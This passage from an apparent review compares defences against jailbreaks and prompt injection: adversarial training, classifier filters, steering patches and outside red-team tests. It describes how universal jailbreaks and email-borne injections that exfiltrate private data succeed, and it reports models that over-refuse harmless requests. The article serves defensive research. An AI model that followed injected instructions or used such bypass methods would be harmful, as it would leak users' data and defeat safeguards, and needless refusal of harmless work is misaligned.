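Markasserithodi and colleagues designed CHASE to test whether resistance to one source of attacks carries over to others. Their attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model called Hermes 4, received no examples of jailbreaks and had to generate its own. The defender was again Llama 3.1 8B.

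The original defender model complied with nearly every version of a successful attack, so its answers usually received equal scores and there was seldom a better one to reinforce. Reinforcement learning still raised its refusals of these attacks from 0 to 48 percent. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers to each attack and fine-tuned the model on the best refusals, together with refusals of plain harmful requests and an equal share of helpful answers to harmless ones.

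The retrained model was tested with five automated attack methods not used in training, on 100 harmful requests from each of two collections. Responses were scored with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a convincing and specific answer, so an answer that complies but is useless scores low. The average score fell 43 percent, from 0.479 to 0.272. Two further rounds of attack and retraining lowered it to 0.162 and then 0.115.

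The protection was uneven. In the first round, one method's score fell by 75 percent on one collection, but PAIR's scores fell by only 20 to 28 percent. On one collection, the model refused 11 percent of PAIR's prompts, the same as before, and the score fell only because its answers were weaker. Attacks in less common languages became more successful on one collection, though their score was still low, at 0.115.

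In the study's most informative experiment, a control, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the training with the same model and settings but used attacks from PAIR instead of their own attacker's. PAIR's score on one collection then fell by 87 percent. The scores of unrelated methods on the same collection changed little, ranging from a 13 percent fall to a 1 percent rise, and the average reduction across all five was only 29 percent. Only the source of the training attacks differed, so this is good evidence that training on a narrow range of attacks protects against only a narrow range. That makes attackers' tendency to repeat themselves a more serious problem, although the evidence is one comparison on one small model.

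CHASE also made the model less useful. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the biggest losses in subjects that need reasoning. It answered only 44 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. It answered 8 percent of safe questions about games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern by pointing out that jailbreaks so often use fictional settings, but it would make the model a poor assistant for a novelist. The model did answer all 100 everyday requests taken from a collection called Alpaca, but this was an easy test because its training had included other requests from the same collection. The paper reports these losses only for the first round, so any further loss from the improvement to 0.115 is unknown.

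AdvGame's version of the same Llama model answered 88 percent of the harmless XSTest requests, slightly more than the original model, so adversarial training does not have to cause heavy over-refusal. AdvGame probably avoided it by training on harmless requests that an attacker had disguised as harmful, whereas CHASE used ordinary harmless requests, which gave the model little practice with borderline cases.

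### Hardening Gemini against prompt injection

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to Google's Gemini, a large commercial model. In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. Ordinary software can check whether this happened, so the tests don't need a language model to judge the result.

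Each attack method searched for a single text that would work across many conversations. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded on over 70 percent of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful attacks in a wide range of invented conversations. For each, they produced a correct answer by adding a warning to the model's instructions, and kept only answers that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar, so that the calendar tests would show whether the lesson carried over to a new tool. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for passport numbers:

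| Scenario | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but an attacker can choose the best method. In the email scenario, the best method's success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 percent, a real improvement but still far from safe. In the calendar scenario, it fell only from 100 to 94.6 percent. The calendar attack also didn't become harder to find, as TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best text, compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0.

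The effect of adversarial training is hard to isolate because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made it easier to attack, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. The effect on usefulness is also hard to isolate. They report no noticeable loss, and the new model ranked alongside other leading models in public comparisons, but how it would have ranked without the training is unknown.

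Training worked much better when combined with a warning about private information. When Shi and colleagues added this warning to Gemini 2.5's instructions, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. With the warning alone, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8 percent, so most of the benefit in this scenario came from the warning. The researchers caution that the warning probably works better in their simple tests than it would against more complex attacks, and that it could interfere when a user does want to share something private.

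### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92 percent of the time on the old model but succeeded only 18 percent of the time on the new one. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The 18 percent is not directly comparable with TAP's 94.6 percent because the prompts also covered other tools, but the difference is large enough to matter.

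Part of the reason is that such a list contains only attacks that worked on the old model, so the test cannot detect new weaknesses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible attacks work on the old checkpoint of the email assistant made by Larch, the invented company, and Larch uses those 100 as its test. After retraining, only 10 of them still work, but 60 of the other 900 now do. The success rate on the test falls from 100 to 10 percent, while the total number of working attacks falls only from 100 to 70, so an attacker will find one almost as easily as before. Training on the same attacks, or on close variants of them, makes the test overstate the improvement even more.

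An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had defeated many published defences. Shi and colleagues found a weaker effect when they tested eight defences around Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods. Attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as older ones in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the older attacks did better, perhaps because the defence had disrupted the search for a good attack without removing the weakness. A careful test therefore includes both adaptive and older attacks.

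By this standard, the AdvGame and CHASE tests were still lenient. PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt to the model they attack, and they succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen model between 7 and 25 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent for HarmBench's fixed list. But Paulus and colleagues ran them with default settings, and nobody had studied AdvGame or CHASE and built an attack for its particular weaknesses. Shi and colleagues also used the same attack methods for training and testing, and they say that protection against unknown attacks cannot be quantified.

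### Cause and duration

There is strong evidence that retraining caused the improvement in the small models. Paulus et al. and Markasserithodi et al. knew exactly which weights they started from and changed one part of the training at a time to see which parts mattered. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial model, because its developer may change the weights, filters and instructions together.

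These experiments provide much less evidence about how long the improvement would last. The researchers tested each model soon after training it, outside any product and without members of the public trying to break it. CHASE's three rounds partly simulate the passage of time, but they use only one attacker and the same kind of judge throughout. Even in CHASE, the result depends on the measure used. Between the first and third rounds, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 51 to 76 percent, but its answers became much less convincing and specific.

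## Experiments on updating the filters around a model

A safety classifier is separate from the main model, so a developer can retrain it without affecting how the model writes or reasons, and can skip most of the tests that a new checkpoint needs. Researchers at Anthropic turned to classifiers partly because retraining the model itself had worked less well than they hoped. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that what a model learned from training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

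### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma and colleagues begin with a list of rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. The rules cover what to block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. The rules on what to allow are essential for keeping false positives down.

A language model with no safety training then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. To produce more examples, the researchers use software to translate and reword these and combine them with known jailbreaks. They add ordinary harmless text, then fine-tune a language model on all this material to score how likely a text is to be harmful.

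Anthropic's 2025 system used two such classifiers. One scored the user's request before the main model answered. The other scored the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cut it off once the score passed a set limit. Both generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate when they were larger or trained on more examples.

When someone finds a bypass, the developer repeats part of this process. If the rules did not cover the harmful material, the developer edits them and generates new examples. If the rules covered it but the classifier failed to recognise it in disguise, the developer generates disguised examples and retrains the classifier. Sharma and colleagues say they fixed weaknesses this way during development, without collecting any examples by hand.

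The training can be very short. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an answer filter that is tiny by current standards, with about 800 million weights. Fine-tuning it on 106,043 corrective examples took 62 minutes on two specialised chips.

### Choosing the threshold

The developer has to choose the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Suppose Larch, the invented company with the email assistant, receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a low threshold, its filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. At a higher threshold, it catches 98 percent and flags 0.1 percent.

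| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 990 | 980 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 50,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.9 percent | 8.9 percent |

Most alarms are false at either threshold because harmful requests are so rare. If Larch's staff spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need about 1,700 hours at the low threshold and about 370 at the higher one. The low threshold catches ten more harmful requests, but raises about 4,000 extra false alarms for each of them. That is a poor trade-off if the harm is a rude joke, but it may be a good one if the harm is help with a weapon. The higher threshold's ten extra misses also matter more when attackers are persistent. If tries are independent, a person who repeats a harmful request needs about 100 tries on average to get past the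 low threshold, but only 50 to get past the higher one.

Lowering the threshold is the quickest response to a bypass because it needs no training, but it always produces more false positives as it catches more attacks. Retraining can reduce both missed attacks and false positives, so a fair test of retraining has to hold the false positive rate steady.

### Learning from one example

Retraining needs examples, and just after a bypass appears, the developer may have only one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, rather than rely on a defence that is strong from the start. Their reason was that people had publicly broken even the best defences, including circuit breakers, within hours of release.

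Their experiment used six known jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones. A filter, Llama Guard 2, checked the requests to each model. For every strategy, the researchers gave the defence one successful attack. A language model summarised how the attack worked, then tried 1,000 times to write similar attacks with other harmful aims. The researchers fine-tuned the filter on these variations and harmless conversations, and set its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless requests as before.

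The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested an altered version of each strategy, to imitate attackers who adjust to a new defence, and the filter cut the success rate of these attacks by a factor of more than 15. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both types together succeeded about 12 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when they used the full set of generated variations.

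How the defence learns also matters. In one alternative, a language model wrote text patterns for ordinary software to search for and block. This worked well against the original strategies, with a more than 15-fold reduction after one example, but much less well against the altered ones. A pattern matches the wording of an attack, which is easy to change, whereas a fine-tuned classifier seems to have learned something more general.

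These are large effects, but the altered attacks were versions of strategies that the filter had trained on. Peng and colleagues did not hold back a whole strategy to test whether training on the other five would help against it. No one studied the retrained filter and tried to beat it either, although the paper acknowledges that attackers who know about the technique may find ways to exploit it.

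The experiment also starts after somebody has noticed a successful attack. In practice, a developer has to find the attack among millions of conversations, and may find it late. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response mainly for cases where each failure does limited damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers to cause serious harm. Even a fast patch may come too late if a single answer could do great harm.

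### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's researchers attacked one filter design, found its weaknesses and replaced it. For the 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400).

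None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier raised an alarm. However, the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, Larch would have refused about 4.4 million of its 10 million requests.

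An improved version blocked over 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The set included some kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. But its rules covered only chemical weapons, and the paid attackers spent their thousands of hours on the earlier prototype, so their testing doesn't show how well the version with the low refusal rate resists human attackers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74 percent.

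A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described attacks that got past this design. Many of them worked because the output classifier was given the answer without the request, and some answers look harmless on their own. More training examples would have done little to help, since the necessary information was missing, so the researchers built an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request. They did not need a new training method, because a classifier trained on requests could do the job when given the whole exchange.

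The exchange classifier used 50 percent more computing power than the old design, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce this. In a two-stage version, a small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing power. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe doesn't block anything by itself, so a false alarm usually only uses some extra computing time.

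Paid attackers tested all four systems. A serious bypass here means an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073 |
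| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

The final version uses about one fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier, and this saving is well measured. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent.

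The evidence on security is weaker because there were so few bypasses. Even if the final version were no more secure than the old design, there would be about a 12 percent chance of seeing at most one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, assuming independent attempts and equally good attackers. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The final version is probably harder to break than the old design, but the table does not establish that it is harder than the two-stage version.

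The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found none in the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. A paid group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

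Bypassing the filters may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the old design. The model normally answered 74 percent correctly, but only 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

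The probe depends on the internal activity of one model, so the developer would probably have to retrain it for each new checkpoint. An ordinary classifier reads only text, so it can stay in place when the main model changes.

### Retraining every week

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) sets out a fixed schedule for updates. HaloGuard is a family of filters from Astroware AI. The company publishes the weights, so deployers can put the filters around any model, but they must install each new version themselves. The method follows Anthropic's, with rules divided into 2,940 narrow subjects. For every harmful subject, the developers also generate harmless requests that use similar words for a legitimate purpose, so that the filter learns to judge a request by its purpose rather than its wording.

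The update cycle lasts seven days. For four days, volunteers and other outside attackers try to break a tool-using assistant with the filter in front of it. For the next three, the developers sort the successful attacks, remove near-duplicates and retrain. In some tests, the attacker has to extract a secret that the developers have planted in the assistant's surroundings, so ordinary software can check whether the attack succeeded, as in the tests on Gemini.

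HaloGuard 2.0 added a filter for answers and extended the cycle to cover it. The developers now decide which of the two filters should have stopped each successful attack, and add the attack to that filter's training data. For the answer filter, a person marks the point where the answer becomes harmful. The developers then pair the harmful answer with a safe answer to the same request, because otherwise the filter could learn to block the request regardless of the answer.

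Averaged over seven public tests, the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 missed 9.5 percent of harmful requests and flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's, but HaloGuard covers many more kinds of harm and faced test questions chosen to be difficult, so the comparison is unfair to it. The developers blame most of the misses on wrong labels in the tests. For example, "Tell me a joke about men" is labeled harmful in one test. But they judged the labels by their own rules, so this is not an independent check.

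These results don't show that the weekly retraining works, because each test score describes only one version of a filter. Measuring the effect of retraining would require comparing successive versions. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists such a comparison, a "hardening curve", as future work, and the account of the weekly cycle by Lenin and colleagues includes no week-by-week results.

### Side effects of small patches

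Lenin and colleagues say more about corrections that went wrong. Their answer filter was flagging too many harmless answers, so they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and retrained the filter. This halved the false positives, but the share of harmful answers that the filter caught fell by 17 percentage points. They concluded that the filter had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

In another attempt, Lenin and colleagues trained the filter on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful. On a test of similar pairs, the share it judged correctly rose from 13.9 to 88 percent. On six public tests, however, its overall F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by only 0.16. Different language models had written the safe and the harmful answers, and the researchers think the filter had partly learned to tell the two writing styles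 apart.

The developers then had the same model write both answers in each pair, and averaged the weights of the corrected filter with those of the original. The overall score rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38 percent. However, the developers had designed the corrective examples partly from the filter's mistakes on the same six tests. They kept exact and near copies of the test items out of the training data, but the corrected filter still had an advantage on those tests. On one of them, the share of harmful answers the filter missed rose slightly, from 28.7 to 30.1 percent.

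The most direct study of side effects, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), measures the damage done when developers repair jailbreaks with a different quick fix, activation steering. This method changes the numbers passing through a model while it runs, pushing it towards refusal without altering its weights. The team collected 400 requests that had drawn harmful answers, 50 for each of eight open-weight models. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as rewordings and translations, and ten harmless requests that resembled the original in structure or vocabulary. A precise repair would make the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the ten harmless requests.

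The experiments tested four steering methods on four small models. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, show the problem clearly. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
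| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

With CAST, the MMLU score hardly changed, but the model stopped answering more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled an attack. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this. On a small Qwen model, by contrast, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful requests from 40 to 93 percent, while the share of similar harmless requests answered fell only from 99 to 94 percent. However, the MMLU score fell by almost five points.

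Canesse and colleagues did not test classifiers or retrained models, so we can infer little about Anthropic's filters or HaloGuard from the size of these losses. But updating a filter can do the same kind of damage while barely changing the overall refusal rate. Suppose one in 1,000 of Larch's requests is about chemistry. A patch that blocked a third of them would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 0.03 percentage points, but chemistry students would find the product useless. There are signs of this in Anthropic's results. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their ordinary classifiers did.

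Patches may also interfere with one another. Canesse and colleagues do not establish how the damage adds up when a developer fixes many failures at once. A filter updated every week would receive dozens of patches in a year, and each could weaken an earlier one or block a little more harmless text.

### The next attack or the last one

Peng and colleagues' tests with altered strategies show that a patch can protect against more than the exact attack that prompted it. It is much less clear whether a patch helps against an attack based on a different idea. The weaknesses that led to the exchange classifier are discouraging, since Anthropic had already trained the old filters on a wide range of disguised requests and still had to redesign the system.

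A useful experiment would be to train a filter on every attack known by a certain date, then compare it with an unpatched copy on attacks that people invented later. If the patched copy stopped many more of the later attacks, that would show that the patches also help against attacks they weren't made for. HaloGuard's weekly rounds could supply the data. Besides counting successful attacks each week, the developers would have to record the number of attempts and the attackers' skill, because the count could fall when attackers lose interest. Rerunning the old attacks on each new version would show whether earlier fixes still worked.

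A real service has delays that these experiments leave out. Anthropic has changed the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model already in public use, but the studies here do not measure how long a bypass typically circulates before a developer notices it. Retraining a small filter in an hour does little good if people have already been using the bypass for a month.

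## Tests of released models by outside experts

Outside experts usually attack the system that customers use, including its filters, rather than a model on a researcher's own computer. Testers from the British government have broken the safeguards of every system they have tried, taking ten minutes on one and more than seven hours on another. Independent testers have found wide gaps between different companies' models.

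### What testers see and what they look for

Some outside testers can only send text to a model and read the reply, as an ordinary customer would, while others get much more access. Before OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and four private red-teaming organisations read the reasoning of the automated monitor that decides whether to block an answer. They could also see immediately how OpenAI's classifiers had labelled each attempt, and AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, acknowledges that real attackers would not have this information. The information helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so a weakness that takes a tester six hours to find might take a criminal much longer.

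Most expert testers look for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) describes these as recipes that a person can use repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information. Someone trying to make a weapon would have dozens of follow-up questions, so a trick that worked only once would be of little use.

Testers do not agree on how often a jailbreak must work to count as universal. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, requires success on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. OpenAI's private testers had to get forbidden answers to several example requests, and OpenAI then ran longer tests on the jailbreak. The people Anthropic paid to attack its prototype filters had to get answers to all ten of its questions.

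### Measuring effort instead of success

An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes, and it can make a weak defence look strong. Suppose that only one in every 1,000 jailbreaks gets past the email assistant made by Larch, the invented company, but that each of these works on every harmful request. The attack success rate is only 0.1 percent, yet anyone who finds a working jailbreak can keep using it. If testing a jailbreak costs $5, an attacker who picks them at random will spend about $5,000 on average to find one that works, and almost nothing after that. This cost is more useful to Larch than the success rate, because the company can ask whether its likely attackers would spend that much and whether a fix has raised the cost.

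Hours of expert work serve the same purpose, but they vary with the expert's skill and experience. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". A skilled tester who already knows a similar system may do in an afternoon what would take a beginner months. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) notes that human testers also often miss highly effective but unnatural-looking inputs that automated searches find.

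Automation may also make expert hours a less reliable measure of the resources an attack requires. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs more computing power but less expert time.

### AISI's tests since 2023

AISI has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, though not all of the evaluations tested safeguards. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. It also reports that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025.

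Davies says his team took about ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, because a public attack they already knew still worked, and over seven hours to jailbreak the later one. So the increase partly measures the difference between reusing an old attack and developing a new one. Requiring a new attack is still a real gain, since many would-be attackers can only copy published ones. But the exact multiple depends on what the testers already knew, and two unnamed models are weak evidence of a trend. The later model's jailbreak also worked about as well as the earlier model's.

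In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI claims this improvement only for the models with the strongest safeguards and for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also found that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. Open-weight models have improved much less than closed ones.

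Davies attributes the gains to deliberate work by the developers, such as adding classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, models that scored higher on a difficult science test were only slightly harder to break, and science scores accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The gap between five hours and ten minutes is stronger evidence for his view, because both tests used the same model, with the same intelligence.

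These times may understate the defenders' progress, because the attackers have improved too. Davies says his team responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. A model that takes seven hours to break in 2026 is probably better defended than one that took seven hours in 2025. But this offers little reassurance to a company worried about determined attackers, since they can also learn.

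### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, from helping with cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model uses tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the version OpenAI gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

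Other outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that they found and OpenAI verified. It does not say this about AISI's jailbreak. Customers therefore had OpenAI's statement that it had responded to AISI's findings, but no independent confirmation that the response had worked.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in repeated rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking the system again after OpenAI changed it. In every round before launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. The model also appeared to do as well on public hacking tests with the jailbreaks as without them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but OpenAI does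 not say that AISI checked the final fixes. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

These results give no sign that cyber safeguards became harder to break between April and July, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI describes the access it gave its private testers for GPT-5.6 as unprecedented, and AISI had much the same access. The extra information could have shortened the search even if the safeguards had become stronger.

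OpenAI tested one fix itself. It used over 700,000 hours of computing, about 80 years on a single specialised chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it completed normally. With the safeguards on, it completed 10 percent before OpenAI strengthened them and none afterwards. This is clear evidence that the fix stopped that attack but much weaker evidence about other attacks, and AISI's experts were finding new ones in hours.

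Cyber misuse also seems harder to filter than biological misuse. On a difficult set of OpenAI's own examples, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6 percent of the cyber ones, probably because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI says that the safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards. It admits that they also hindered honest users, who could retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

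### What a jailbreak costs at four companies

Customers cannot easily tell from AISI's times which company's model is safest, because AISI rarely publishes the times with the models' names. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, names the models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested closed models from four companies with the same attacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can form over 100 million valid combinations, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500.

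The test requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that did so again were tried on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72.

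| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

An attacker choosing at random would test about 16 combinations on average before finding one that works on Grok 4.5. The expert's choices worked 77 percent of the time, so an attacker with similar experience would usually succeed on the first or second try. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok at $24. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting the cost of a real attack.

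The true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than measured. In a sample of 600 answers labeled by humans, the automated judges missed 23.6 percent of the successful attacks. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would score only about 69 percent and fall below the threshold. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, and some may have been useless. Timm and colleagues think this would not change the ranking, given the size of the gaps, and that seems right.

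The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound and is consistent with many jailbreaks. If one in every 330 of the 100 million combinations worked on Fable 5, or about 300,000 in total, 1,000 random draws would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none. The expert's failure to find any suggests that the true number is lower, but the expert tried only 500 combinations.

The tests also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, because these cost too much to run at this scale. This omission matters a lot for the strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours a few months earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in every round before launch. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, but AISI's experts could also study the defence and change their approach, while FAR.AI chose its combinations in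 advance. Timm and colleagues therefore call their standard a minimum. Failing it is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing it shows only that common, ready-made attacks don't work.

On the same leaderboard, the expert's choices included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse of Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. This resembles AISI's finding that developers can guard against one kind of request while leaving a model exposed to others. The test can't measure progress by the two strongest companies, because their older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had already reached zero universal jailbreaks.

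Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the Anthropic and OpenAI models to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. This is plausible and fits Davies's view, but comparing companies cannot prove it, since their models differ in many other ways. Random combinations nearly always worked best in the models and domains where the expert also did best, so companies with weaker defences could use random tests to find their weakest areas cheaply, without hiring an expert.

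### A newer model that was easier to persuade

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covers a much wider range of harm, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. Nicola Franco, a researcher at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and in a later round tested the newer Fable 5.1. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

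Franco used four families of automated attack. Fixed disguises, which change the form of a request in a set way, succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in about 47,000 attempts on each of the two earlier models. Attacks that rewrote the request after each refusal did far better, though Franco did not complete this part of the study. The other two families were a branching search, which develops several versions of a request and keeps the most promising, and a single persuasive rewording. Franco ran both in full against all three models, with these results in percent:

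| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search succeeded | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Persuasion succeeded | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Branching search, where there was a reply | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion, where there was a reply | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

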